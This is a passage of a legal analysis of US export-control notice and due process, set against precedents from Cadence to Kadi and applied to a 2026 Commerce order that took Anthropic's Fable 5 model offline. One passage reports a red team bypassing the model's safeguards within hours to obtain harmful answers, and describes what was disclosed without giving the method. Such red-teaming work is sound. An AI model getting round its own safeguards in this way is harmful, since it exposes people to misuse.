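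A letter Cadence received in November 2021 is an example of the older practice. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, BIS warned Cadence that one customer, Central South CAD Center, might be a front for the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university. The addresses were grounds for suspicion, since Cadence's records placed the customer at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha and the university had a campus address at 54 Deya Road in the same city.

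The wider concern in 2025 had some basis, because American chip-design software had reached a military user before. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay $140.6 million over sales in China worth $45.3 million. But evidence about one disguised customer supports a control on that customer, and perhaps on others like it, much better than it supports a control on every chip designer in China.

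The timing also suggests that BIS had motives besides military risk. China had suspended exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for cars, aircraft and weapons, and was negotiating with the United States. On the day BIS wrote to Cadence, it also told Enterprise Products Partners, an American pipeline company, that shipments of ethane and butane posed an "unacceptable risk" of Chinese military use. Because BIS used nearly the same words for chip-design software and natural gas liquids, its findings reveal little about the military risk of either.

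On July 2, 40 days after the letter to Cadence, BIS withdrew the requirements. Under a trade deal, China had agreed to review export applications for controlled items and the United States to cancel its countermeasures. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) treats the withdrawal as part of carrying out that deal. Commerce did not immediately comment. A source familiar with the government's discussions told Reuters that the United States had "escalated to de-escalate", adding restrictions so that it could trade them away.

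One anonymous source does not prove that the risk finding was a pretext. Officials may have had both aims, and foreign policy is also a lawful purpose for an export control. But BIS told the companies that the risk of military use was unacceptable, and it is hard to see how Chinese permits for rare earths made chip-design software less useful to the Chinese military.

The license requirement had a limited cost for Cadence. Its revenue in China fell from $128 million in the second quarter of 2024 to $121 million in the second quarter of 2025, while its total revenue rose by about 20 percent. Cadence attributed the fall mainly to the requirement, which was in force for less than half of the quarter. It also warned investors that customers might have found replacements during that time. Reinsch describes this danger in his CSIS column on the Anthropic order, though Cadence did not report that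 any customer had switched.

The letters of 2025 are the closest precedent for the June 2026 order. In both cases BIS or its parent department told companies privately that there was an unacceptable risk, gave the public almost no facts, and withdrew the requirement within weeks in return for a concession. The differences mostly make the 2026 order look weaker. BIS wrote to all three leading suppliers of chip-design software and restricted one country, while Lutnick wrote to one developer and restricted every country. Sending chip-design software to China is also plainly an export, so BIS did not have to stretch the meaning of that word. But Anthropic's case is a better precedent for later withdrawals, because the concession was relevant to the stated risk. A new filter makes a model harder to misuse.

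### Files for 3D-printed guns

In 2012 the American group Defense Distributed posted files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic gun or gun parts. In May 2013 the State Department warned the group that it might have exported technical data on weapons without permission. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas recounts what followed over the next ten years.

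Defense Distributed took the files down and asked the State Department which ones were subject to export controls. The department eventually said that some were. The group sued in 2015, arguing in part that the restriction violated its right to free speech. The trial court denied its request for a preliminary injunction, and the appeals court upheld the denial. The courts did not issue a final ruling on the free-speech question.

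In a June 2018 settlement, the State Department agreed to temporarily stop controlling the files, and on July 27 it approved them for public release. A group of states led by Washington sued almost immediately. In November 2019, in *Washington v. U.S. Department of State*, a federal judge in Seattle set aside the change because the State Department had not given Congress the required notice and had not adequately explained why files it had treated as a security risk for five years were now safe to publish.

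In January 2020 the government moved control of most ordinary firearms, and of the related files, from the State Department to Commerce. It had been working on this change since 2015. Published software is normally outside the EAR, so a person could have escaped the new rules by posting a file online. Commerce therefore wrote an exception into section 734.7. A file for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, stays under the EAR even after someone posts it online, if it is ready for use in a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

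The states won an order blocking the transfer of the gun files to Commerce, but an appeals court reversed it, and the transfer took full effect in May 2021. Defense Distributed was still suing the State Department, partly to enforce the settlement. In March 2023 Judge Pitman dismissed the case because the department no longer regulated the files. Commerce did, but it was not a party to the lawsuit. Pitman's court also could not award the $5 million the group wanted for breach of the settlement, because Congress requires contract claims of that size against the government to be brought in a different court.

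The exception in section 734.7 shows that BIS can keep some posted files under the EAR while leaving other published material alone, and that such a rule can stay in force for years. BIS drew the line at files that a machine can use directly, so a book about gunsmithing remains uncontrolled. Weights are also ready for a machine to use, and a similar rule could cover them while leaving research papers alone. But BIS would need a good way of deciding which weights to include, because the same weights can be used to plan an attack or translate a recipe, whereas a gun file is used to make a gun. The rule also came too late to recover any copies that people had downloaded since 2012.

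The settlement shows risks for both sides of the Anthropic dispute. A developer that negotiates the end of a restriction gets little lasting protection if another agency can impose a new one, or if someone else can persuade a court to undo the deal. The State Department lost in court in 2019 over a decision to regulate less, so officials may need to give reasons for lifting a restriction as well as for imposing one.

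### Comparing the four controls

| Control | Public notice | Published reasons | Breadth | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software | A proposal in 2015, then a rule in 2021 with comments | Fairly full, including replies to objections | All exporters, with most countries exempt | March 2022 until at least August 2026 |
| Satellite-image software | A published rule, with comments after it took effect | Only the legal grounds | All exporters of one narrow kind of program, to every country but Canada | At least three years |
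| Chip-design software | None from BIS | None from BIS beyond the risk finding in the letters | Three companies, and all customers in China | Less than six weeks |
| Gun files | A private warning in 2013, then a published rule in 2020 | Commerce explained its rule; the State Department did not adequately explain its 2018 reversal | Anyone who posts a ready-to-use file | Commerce's rule has applied in full since May 2021 |

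The controls that lasted were published, applied to every exporter and described what they covered in technical terms. The rules on intrusion software and gun files also came with explanations that people could dispute, and those disputes improved the intrusion software rule. The satellite-image control lasted for years with hardly any explanation, perhaps because it was so narrow that few companies had a reason to oppose it. The private letters had the broadest effect on customers and ended soonest.

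Publishing a rule may not be what makes it last. An agency has good reason to write a careful public rule when it wants a permanent control, and to send a letter it can withdraw in a day when it wants something to bargain with. The letters to Cadence and the others ended after six weeks, but they may have achieved what officials wanted.

Four cases are also a small sample, and private letters are underrepresented in it. The 2025 letters became known because two of the recipients had public shareholders and the loss was large enough to report. The 2021 letter about a single customer became known through a criminal case. BIS may have sent other letters about software that have stayed in force for years without anyone outside the companies that received them knowing.

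Duration is a poor measure of success. None of these histories includes good evidence that a control kept software from anyone determined to get it. The intrusion software rule is the best drafted of the four, but it took effect in the United States more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision, which is too long for an official worried about a newly released model.

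## Giving notice of a restriction

Under section 744.22 of the EAR, BIS can announce a new license requirement by amending the regulations, by publishing a separate notice in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), or "individually by specific notice". Anyone can read the first two, but usually only the recipient sees the third, which is called an is-informed letter.

A published rule binds every exporter it describes, and customers can check whether it affects them. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS informed all "U.S. persons" by published rule that certain help with making advanced chips in China needed a license. BIS also created a Temporary General License that let some factories in China keep producing goods for use elsewhere.

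Congress also learns more from a published rule than from a letter. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title requires the president to notify two congressional committees in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR and explain its purpose. A letter doesn't amend the EAR, so Congress wasn't entitled to an explanation of the letter that took Fable 5 offline, though it was entitled to one for the 2020 rule on satellite-image software, which affected few companies.

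A letter binds only the company that receives it. BIS does not have to send customers a copy or warn them, but section 4816 of the U.S. Code lets Commerce set up a system for giving information about controlled items to potential customers, suppliers and business partners. The information can be classified, and Commerce can grant security clearances to the people who need it. Commerce could use such a system to warn a large cloud company privately, but not to warn millions of individual users.

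Section 744.22 does not forbid the recipient of a letter to disclose it. Anthropic announced its order the same evening, and Cadence told investors about its 2025 letter. Unless BIS publishes the letter, customers depend on what the recipient chooses to tell them.

### The mechanics of a letter

Part 744 of the EAR contains about ten provisions for is-informed notices, and most follow the same procedure. Only BIS's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give specific notice or direct someone else to give it. The notice can be oral, but a signed written notice must follow within two working days. The table is based on BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) and on later copies of sections 744.22 and 744.23.

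| Section | Risk | Who may give notice | Writing after oral notice | Required contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2 to 744.4 | Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons | The Deputy Assistant Secretary, or someone at that official's direction | Within two working days | That a license is required |
| 744.11(c)(3) | A party acting against US interests | The same | Within two working days | The license requirement, limits on license exceptions, and how BIS will review applications |
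| 744.21 | Military users in certain countries | The same | Within two working days | That a license is required |
| 744.22 | Military-intelligence users in certain countries | Not stated | Not stated | That a license is required |
| 744.23 | Supercomputers and advanced chipmaking | The same as 744.2 | Within two working days | That a license is required |

Only section 744.22, which Lutnick cited, omits the usual sentences. This may be an oversight, since BIS included them in *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, which it issued in 2023. Because of the omission, Anthropic could not easily object that the wrong official had signed. That objection would be weak anyway, because Congress gave the power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the deputy assistant secretary works under him.

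The omission matters more for oral notice, because if a phone call can be "specific notice" under section 744.22, an official could create a license requirement by phone and never confirm it in writing. According to press accounts, the government called Anthropic on June 12, about four hours before the letter arrived, and demanded that it take both models down. That is different from informing the company that exports needed a license. A company that gets such a call should write down the time, ask which section the official is using, and request written confirmation.

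Notice takes effect when BIS informs the exporter. Under section 744.1, an exporter whose shipment is already on its way when notice arrives "may not proceed any further" without a license. BIS wrote this rule for physical goods. A chipmaker, for example, might have to stop a crate at an airport. A reply from a hosted model takes seconds to send, so very little is in transit at any time. But each new reply could be a new export, and the rule gives a customer no time to finish a task.

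None of these provisions requires BIS to give the facts behind its finding. Even section 744.11(c)(3), which has the fullest list of what a notice must contain, requires BIS to state only the license requirement, any limits on license exceptions and how it will review applications. Lutnick therefore did not break the notice rules by leaving out his reasons, but the omission did make a license harder to get. An applicant under section 744.22 must include "all known information" about the military-intelligence user or use, and a company may have nothing to report if BIS has not told it which users concern it.

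### ECRA's exemption from rulemaking procedure

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain its final decision. Section 4821 of ECRA exempts export controls from these duties and from the APA's chapter on court review. It also exempts them from the APA's requirement that an agency briefly state its grounds for refusing a written application, though BIS's own regulations provide for the agency to give reasons when it intends to refuse a license.

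Congress did not exempt export controls from section 552 of the Act, which requires agencies to publish rules of general applicability. An agency cannot use an unpublished rule against a person who had no actual and timely notice of it. This would not have helped Anthropic, which received notice in a letter addressed to its chief executive. It could help another developer if Commerce privately decided that every model with similar hacking abilities needed a license and then tried to penalize that developer without having told it.

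The export statute of 1979 had a similar exemption, but Congress added a statement of intent. According to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress wanted agencies to propose export rules for comment before they took effect, "to the extent practicable", and to give a meaningful opportunity for comment even when a rule took effect at once. Section 4821 has no such statement, so BIS is freer today to issue most controls without inviting comment.

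#### Emerging technologies

By contrast, the text of Section 4817 reproduced by FindLaw requires public comment in the process for identifying emerging technologies and allows interim controls only on technology identified through that process. The government responds that an interim control must be imposed quickly to be useful.

The 1979 statute weakens that answer. Congress had expressly considered rules that took effect before comments were received, so it knew how to describe that order. It did not describe that order in section 4817, although the government can reply that it did not forbid it either.

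The agencies could satisfy both sides by taking comments on a category, such as models that can take over a defended network without help, and formally identifying it as an emerging technology. Commerce could then send a letter on the day a new model turned out to fit that category. Section 4817 sets no minimum length for the comment period, and because of the exemption in section 4821, the agencies would not have to answer every comment as they would for an ordinary rule. The administration had worried about Mythos models since April 2026, so it probably had time for a short comment period before June. But nobody has reported that it identified such a category, so this reading would not justify the June letter.

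Commerce must also report to several congressional committees at least every 180 days on its actions under section 4817. A report covering the June 12 letter is therefore due by December 9, 2026.

### Fair notice and the riflescope case

Even when ECRA excuses an agency from taking public comments, the Constitution still requires fair notice. The Due Process Clause bars the government from punishing people for breaking a rule they could not reasonably have understood or discovered. This limits penalties but doesn't necessarily prevent BIS from imposing a license requirement for future conduct.

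The case closest to a private export designation concerned Doli Pulungan, an Indonesian citizen who tried in 2007 to buy 100 Leupold Mark 4 CQ/T riflescopes in the United States and send them to Indonesia. According to the federal trial court, the Western District of Wisconsin (2008), the first person he approached refused to help, and the second was a local law enforcement agent, who reported him to the FBI.

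Pulungan acted as if he had something to hide. He lied to business associates about the number of scopes and where they were going, offered $1,000 for scopes that sold for $700, and planned to route them through Saudi Arabia. He thought the United States banned military exports to Indonesia, but that embargo, imposed in 1999, had ended in 2005, two years earlier.

Prosecutors charged him under a different rule. The State Department's munitions list covered riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications", and exporting them without a license was a crime. The list did not name the Leupold scope. The manufacturer had put the scope on sale in 2002 and then asked the State Department about it. In 2003 the department replied privately that the scope was covered.

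Before the trial, Pulungan asked for more information about this decision. Judge Crabb (2008) refused. She reasoned that the government's reason for putting the scope on the list was no more relevant to his guilt than Congress's reason for banning cocaine is to a drug dealer's. At trial, a State Department official testified that the department considered the scope covered, but he would not explain what the military specifications were or how the scope met them. The prosecutors did not produce the decision. Crabb then instructed the jury that the scope was covered as a matter of law. The jury convicted Pulungan, and Crabb sentenced him to four years in prison.

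The appeals court reversed the conviction in June 2009. Chief Judge Easterbrook (2009), in *United States of America v. Doli Syarief Pulungan*, accepted that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department put on the munitions list "in regulations". But the decision about the Leupold scope was not in a regulation. He compared keeping an unpublished designation in a drawer until a criminal trial to the tactics of "totalitarian régimes". The government had to prove that the scope met military specifications, though it might be able to do so without revealing secrets in open court.

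Pulungan would have won even if the scope had been covered. The government conceded that it had to prove he knew a license was required, and Easterbrook found too little evidence that he did. A retailer had stated in red type on its web page that it could not export the scope, but sellers restrict shipping for many reasons, and Amazon had a similar notice for a chocolate bar. Pulungan also believed in an embargo that no longer existed, but this did not show that he knew about the licensing rule.

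Because of this second ground, a government lawyer could argue that the passage about secret law was unnecessary to the result and so does not bind later courts. The passage is still a clear warning about how judges may react to a private designation. Easterbrook also suggested the simple solution of adding the products officials have tested to the published regulation and stating that the list is not complete.

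Experienced exporters have had less success with claims that a rule is too vague. In *United States v. Lachman* (2004), executives who had sold India a control panel for a press that can make rocket parts argued that nobody could tell what Commerce meant by equipment "specially designed" for such work. The federal appeals court in Boston disagreed, partly because people in their business could have asked Commerce. It also treated officials' unpublished views about the phrase as irrelevant. In *United States v. Wu* (2013), the same court rejected a vagueness claim by exporters who had sold electronics to Chinese military buyers. But it threw out the convictions that depended on State Department decisions made after the shipments, because the trial judge had told the jury to accept those decisions.

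These rulings are fairly consistent. A company that trades in sensitive goods has to study broad published rules and ask when it is unsure, but it does not have to guess what officials have decided in private.

A fair-notice requirement also applies to civil penalties, even though BIS generally need not prove that a company knew it was breaking the law. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of a rule on toxic waste but cancelled General Electric's $25,000 fine, because the company could not have known of that reading in advance.

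### Applying fair notice to the June letter

Unlike Pulungan, Anthropic could not claim to be unaware of a license requirement after reading the letter, which named both models. The letter also left little doubt that Lutnick meant to cover every foreign person and every destination.

The letter was less clear about what counted as an export. According to HEAL Security, it used the EAR's ordinary definitions, which do not clearly cover a customer abroad querying a hosted model. BIS had also not withdrawn its 2014 advice that using a hosted program does not export it. A company could have read the letter, secured the weights and kept serving customers. Lutnick wanted the models offline, according to reports of his exchange with Amodei, but a criminal prohibition should be clear enough in writing that a company does not need a phone call to understand it.

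If Commerce had tried to fine Anthropic for foreign customers' use of its models before the letter, the company would have had an excellent fair-notice defense. For use after the letter, the defense would have been respectable but much riskier, since Anthropic evidently understood what Lutnick wanted, and few companies would risk prosecution to test it.

The letter took effect at once, and Anthropic needed more than four hours to shut the models down. Commerce could have called any replies users received during that time unlicensed exports. BIS could have avoided this by issuing a temporary license for an orderly shutdown, much like the one it gave chip factories in 2022. S&P Global attributes the worldwide shutdown to the difficulty of telling US and foreign users apart at scale, so a longer compliance period might have let some Americans keep their access.

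Customers had the worst notice. Many learned of the restriction when the service stopped, and they could not read its terms until Bloomberg published the letter, on June 16 according to Harvard Law Review. As in Pulungan's case, officials had told the supplier but not the buyers. A customer who innocently used Fable 5 that evening would have had a strong defense against any penalty. That defense would not have restored the service, and fair notice does not entitle customers to a warning that a supplier is about to stop.

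Spencer Fane advises companies to address this risk in their contracts. Ordinary clauses on events outside a supplier's control may not clearly cover a government order that removes a model. The firm suggests agreeing in advance whether the provider must move customers to another model, and how quickly. This helps large customers, but someone with a monthly subscription cannot negotiate terms.

In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked Lutnick whether officials had given Anthropic the facts behind their concern and a chance to fix the problem before the formal order. They also asked whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other developers, and whether it would use public rulemaking if it planned to apply the control generally.

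### Speed and secrecy

A public proposal can do harm when the danger is an unfixed flaw. Suppose Commerce had responded to a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards by proposing a rule on June 12 and inviting comments for 30 days. Even if Commerce had not described the bypass, attackers would have known that it existed and had a month to look for it. A foreign laboratory could have spent the same month collecting Fable 5's replies to train its own model. If the rule restricted access to weights, even a day's warning might be enough for someone to copy the file.

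This is a good argument against a comment period before an emergency order, but a much weaker one for keeping the order secret. Officials could have withheld the technical details and still published the license requirement, its legal basis and its expected duration on the day it took effect. Secrecy also achieved little in June, because shutting down a product with hundreds of millions of users made it obvious that something was wrong, and Anthropic announced within hours that it believed a bypass was the reason.

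The harm caused by not publishing the order is hard to measure. More than a hundred technology executives complained in a letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, that the order had "created market uncertainty" and taken the best models away from defenders. Most of the harm to defenders came from the restriction itself and would have happened under a published order too. The uncertainty was at least partly avoidable. Customers did not know whether to wait a week or move to another supplier, and competing developers could not tell whether their own models might be next. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order left developers and customers worried about how willing the government was to intervene.

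Just Security suggests that Commerce should have published guidance on the kind of threat it was addressing, what would remove the threat, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. Revealing that other models were likely to have it could help attackers, but the first two points seem safe to publish in general terms. Miller reports that Lutnick did announce the end of the restriction publicly, writing on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn".

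A better approach would be to give the company a private notice with enough technical detail to reproduce and fix the flaw, and give the public a short notice of what the company may no longer do and for how long. Similarly, security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish the details after the maker has had time to fix it.

### The European rule on informing exporters

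National authorities in the EU can also require a license by informing a single exporter. Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821 lets them do this for an item that is not on the EU's control list if it is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or their missiles, for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in military goods exported without permission. Article 5 gives them a similar power over surveillance technology that might help a government repress people or seriously violate human rights.

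An EU exporter that already knows of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a license. An American exporter that knows it is supplying a military-intelligence user needs a license even if BIS has not written to it.

Article 4 would not easily support a copy of the June order. Its military end-use ground applies only to embargoed countries and mainly covers items that are built into weapons or used to make them. A government that wanted to restrict a French or German model worldwide would more likely use Article 9, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The government would then have to give the European Commission its precise reasons, and the Commission would publish the measure.

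An authority that informs an exporter under Article 4 must tell its customs service and, where appropriate, the other member states and the Commission. The regulation does not expressly require it to give the exporter reasons. That duty comes from the general EU principle of good administration and from national law. In Germany, for example, a written administrative decision normally has to state the main facts and legal grounds, and a person with a legitimate interest can demand written confirmation of an oral one. Security exceptions can limit how much the authority reveals, but it must justify restricting a European exporter's right to reasons. Part 744 gives American exporters no such right.

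### A checklist for a sound notice

American law requires only some of the elements below, but an order that includes all of them will be easier to obey and defend. The examples assume that BIS wants to restrict a hosted model after someone has found a bypass.

1. Item: Give the model's name and version, and state whether the order covers its weights, hosted access, particular outputs or some combination. Mention modified versions if the order includes them.
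2. Transactions: Describe the forbidden acts in ordinary words as well as legal ones. "Answering requests from accounts in the listed countries" is clearer than "export".
3. Persons: Identify the affected users by something the company can check, such as an account's billing country or the institution that holds it. Deal separately with the company's own foreign employees.
4. Authority: Cite the exact provision and the finding it requires. If the order rests on section 4817, state when the agencies identified the technology and took comments.
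5. Reasons: Give the facts as fully as security allows. If officials must leave something out, they should say so and provide a general description, such as "testers bypassed the safeguards in most attempts".
6. Compliance period: Set a date and time, and authorize whatever the company must do to shut down safely. If the danger is too urgent for any delay, explain why and allow critical users such as hospitals a short extension.
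7. Contact: Name an official who can answer questions about scope the same day, including at night and on weekends, and who can confirm the answers in writing.
8. Expiry: Choose an end date, perhaps 14 or 30 days away, after which BIS must renew the order on current evidence.
9. Route to relief: Explain how to apply for a license, what change would persuade BIS to lift the order, who decides and by when. Include a way for customers to ask for an exemption.

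## Relying on evidence that cannot be published

Officials may have good reasons for not publishing the evidence behind a restriction. How much they can disclose, and to whom, depends on the reason:

- Intelligence sources: An agency may know from an informant or an intercepted message that a foreign army is using a model. This evidence is normally classified. Officials can often say what worries them without saying how they know, but sometimes even the subject would expose the source.
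- A live security weakness: The developer needs the whole method immediately, but the public can wait for the fix.
- Another company's confidential report: The company that wrote it may want to protect its research methods or its relationship with the developer. Officials can usually deal with this by removing some details or limiting who may read the report.
- Unpublished test results: Officials can usually release these while holding back the test itself.

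Only the first kind is normally classified, but one file can contain all four. Amazon's report was confidential and described a live weakness. It alarmed the Commerce Department, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The NSA's view of Fable 5 may have rested on classified work, and CAISI had its own test results. If officials keep a whole file secret because part of it is classified, they withhold much more than they need to, as President Clinton did in his 1996 order on encryption.

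The UK AI Security Institute showed how much a tester can safely disclose. On June 9, three days before the order, its red-team lead, Xander Davies, posted that his team had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards "within a few hours of access" and got harmful answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the bypass sometimes also worked on multi-step tasks. Davies disclosed what the bypass achieved and how long it took to develop, but not how to do it. Lutnick could have included a similar two-sentence summary in his letter.

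### The American due process test

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving a person, including a company, of life, liberty or property "without due process of law". A company must first show that the government took away something the clause protects. A court then decides what procedure the company should have had, using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. The court weighs the importance of what the company lost, the risk that the procedure led to a mistake (and how much a better procedure would reduce that risk), and the government's interest, including the burden of providing more procedure.

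Courts have applied this test to secret evidence mostly in cases about terrorism and foreign investment.

#### National Council of Resistance of Iran

In October 1999 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright renewed the designation of the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, as a foreign terrorist organization. She also designated the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which she considered the same group under another name. The designations froze any money they had in American banks, barred many of their members from the country and made it a crime to support them. The statute let Albright rely on hearsay, press stories and classified material without showing any of it to the groups.

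In the D.C. Circuit's *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), Judge Sentelle rejected the government's argument that the groups had no constitutional rights, because the council had an office in Washington and claimed an interest in a small American bank account. The State Department therefore had to tell the groups that a designation was coming, give them the unclassified evidence and let them reply, at least in writing. It could show the classified evidence to the judges alone. It could also delay notice until after the designation, but only if it showed a "particularized need."

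The department had argued that mistakes were unlikely because the secretary had to consult the attorney general and the Treasury and notify Congress. Sentelle answered that consulting other officials is no substitute for telling the person affected. Similarly, having several agencies review an AI model may improve the decision but does not give the developer a chance to correct it.

Sentelle left the designations in force while the department reconsidered them, so a company can win this kind of case and still be restricted. The D.C. Circuit (2003) later found that the department had met the constitutional requirements. But in another case, the department told the People's Mojahedin of its decision one day before publishing it and provided an unclassified summary only afterwards. The D.C. Circuit (2010) sent that case back because a group cannot use a summary to change a decision that officials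 have already made.

#### Al Haramain

In February 2004 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, froze the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon while it investigated possible links to terrorism. OFAC did not say what it suspected. The only item it specifically asked for was a copy of a Koran that the charity had given to prisoners, so the charity guessed that the Koran might be the problem. The charity also guessed, correctly, that OFAC was interested in a donation of more than $150,000 for Chechnya. OFAC designated the charity that September, left its request for reconsideration unanswered for more than two years, and gave its full reasons only when it renewed the designation in February 2008.

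In the Ninth Circuit's *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012), Judge Graber allowed OFAC to use classified evidence that the charity could not see. But she held that OFAC should have considered ways to reduce the unfairness, such as giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the file. OFAC had argued that this would be too much work, but not that it would endanger security. Graber was unconvinced, partly because OFAC had produced a three-page summary in another case.

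She also held that OFAC should have given its reasons in time. A press release seven months after the freeze had covered only one of the three reasons, and she did not count a chance to guess the others as notice.

The charity still lost its due process claims. Graber required it to show that a fair procedure could plausibly have changed the result. The charity had known about the Chechen donation and had failed to satisfy OFAC. After reading the classified file, Graber was confident that OFAC would have made the same decision anyway. According to the Charity & Security Network, the government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the case, so the ruling still binds federal courts in the western states, including California, where Anthropic is based.

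#### Ralls

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in March 2012. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, decided the deal threatened national security. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects, but neither he nor CFIUS showed Ralls any evidence.

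The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's actions. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014), Judge Henderson still ruled for Ralls because the company was challenging the procedure, not the president's conclusion. She required the government to tell Ralls what it was doing, give it the unclassified evidence and let it rebut that evidence. Ropes & Gray (2014) quotes her finding that Ralls had "substantial property interests" and had lost them without due process.

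The ruling has limits. A JD Supra commentary notes that Ralls had a property interest because it had already completed the purchase, whereas most buyers go to CFIUS first. Morgan Lewis adds that executive privilege might let the government withhold even some unclassified material, and that Ralls could not challenge the finding that it was a threat.

The trial court ordered CFIUS to disclose its unclassified evidence and factual findings to Ralls, consider a written rebuttal and send the president a new recommendation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. In November 2014 CFIUS gave Ralls 3,487 pages, as reported in Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. Although none of this material was classified, the government had shown Ralls none of it before ordering the company to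 sell.

#### Kaspersky

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered most federal agencies to begin removing software made by Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, within 90 days. It gave the company about two months to respond and promised a final decision by mid-December. Kaspersky argued that it should have had a chance to respond before the department issued the order, according to SecurityWeek.

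No appeals court answered that argument, because Congress enacted a broader ban that December. In the D.C. Circuit's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), Judge Tatel held that the law was not an unconstitutional legislative punishment. He dismissed the challenge to the department's order because cancelling the order would not help Kaspersky while the law remained in force.

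The case therefore does not establish that the department's procedure was good enough, though the procedure was much better than the one Anthropic got. The department published the order and set a period for replies. An official also explained the order at a public hearing without having to reveal a secret source. She cited Kaspersky officials' ties to Russian intelligence, Russian laws that could force the company to help, and the deep access that any antivirus program has to a computer.

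Tatel also described the ban as "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". The June order differs because it stopped a company from serving other people.

#### What officials must do and may withhold

Under these decisions, the government must normally tell the company what action it is taking, give it the unclassified evidence and consider a written reply. In the Ninth Circuit, the government must also give reasons and look for a safe way to convey the substance of classified evidence. It does not have to reveal the classified evidence or hold anything like a trial.

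In an emergency, the government may also act before hearing from the party affected. OFAC can freeze a charity's money without warning because the charity might move it. That reason is much weaker when a cooperative American developer runs the model on its own servers. Warning Anthropic would hardly have defeated the June order, and officials did call the company hours before the letter arrived. The emergency might have justified acting before Anthropic could reply, but it did not justify withholding the reasons afterwards.

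### Whether a developer has a protected interest

All these protections depend on the developer losing something that the Due Process Clause covers. Courts have not settled whether serving foreign users qualifies.

The government would say that exporting is a privilege. BIS uses the word in its regulations, where one heading refers to "denying export privileges". In *Buttfield v. Stranahan*, a 1904 case about tea imports, the Supreme Court wrote that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. ECRA also lets Commerce impose new license requirements, so a developer always knows its freedom to export could end. On this view, Anthropic lost an opportunity the law never guaranteed, and Commerce owed it no hearing.

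A developer would reply by citing *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which the Supreme Court rejected a rigid distinction between rights and privileges and asked whether existing law gave a person a legitimate claim to the benefit. The EAR allow exports without a license unless a rule requires one, so Anthropic needed no permission on June 11. It also had contracts and paying subscribers. Ralls had a property interest in what it had bought, even though it could have known that the president might undo the purchase. *Buttfield* concerned Congress's power to set the terms of trade for everyone, not an official's decision about one company.

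The developer seems to have the better argument about existing contracts, while the government seems to have the better one about customers the developer has not yet found. A developer that waits for BIS's permission before first selling a model abroad would have a much weaker claim than one already serving customers.

Commerce's decision to act by letter also affects a due process claim. Courts have long held that the government owes people no individual hearing before it adopts a general rule, because it could not hear everyone the rule affects. A letter to one company about facts particular to it is more like a judgment against that company. BIS could therefore weaken the claim by publishing a rule for all models of a certain kind, but it would then have to justify the rule more broadly.

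Customers have less protection than the developer. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, because the decision affected them only indirectly. Americans who lost access to Fable 5 were in a similar position. The hospital in Toronto probably could not invoke the Due Process Clause, since American courts have held that a foreign organization without property or presence in the country has no due process rights.

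Suppose a court did find that Anthropic had a protected interest. The loss was large, though it lasted only 18 days. The risk of error was high because the government offered only verbal evidence and relied, at least in part, on a report from a company that also competes with Anthropic. A better procedure would have taken little effort, since an official could have told Anthropic in one sentence whether the order was based on the report it had already seen.

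The government's best answer is that Anthropic soon got a chance to respond. The company's technical staff met Commerce officials three days after the letter, whereas the Oregon charity waited four years for a full explanation. Graber accepted that an agency might sometimes act too fast to prepare a statement of reasons. Whether the meetings were enough depends on what officials disclosed in them, which is not public.

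Unlike the charity, Anthropic could probably show that a fair procedure might have changed the result, because it had tests suggesting that other public models could do the same things. A technical error is also easier to correct than a suspicion about a group's motives, since both sides can rerun the test.

### European and British courts

European judges ask more directly whether the evidence supports the decision. In 2001 a United Nations committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze in 2008 because nobody had told Kadi the evidence against him. The European Commission then sent him the committee's short summary of its reasons and kept his assets frozen.

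In *Kadi II* (2013), the court ruled for Kadi again. A restriction needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis", meaning that at least one stated reason must be specific, supported by evidence and enough to justify the decision by itself. Kadi did not have to prove his innocence. Most of the reasons in the summary were detailed enough, but he had answered them, the authorities had produced no evidence to support them, and the court would not assume that undisclosed evidence existed. Authorities that want to rely on secret evidence can show it to the judges, who must decide whether the secrecy is justified and how much weight to give evidence that the person could not answer.

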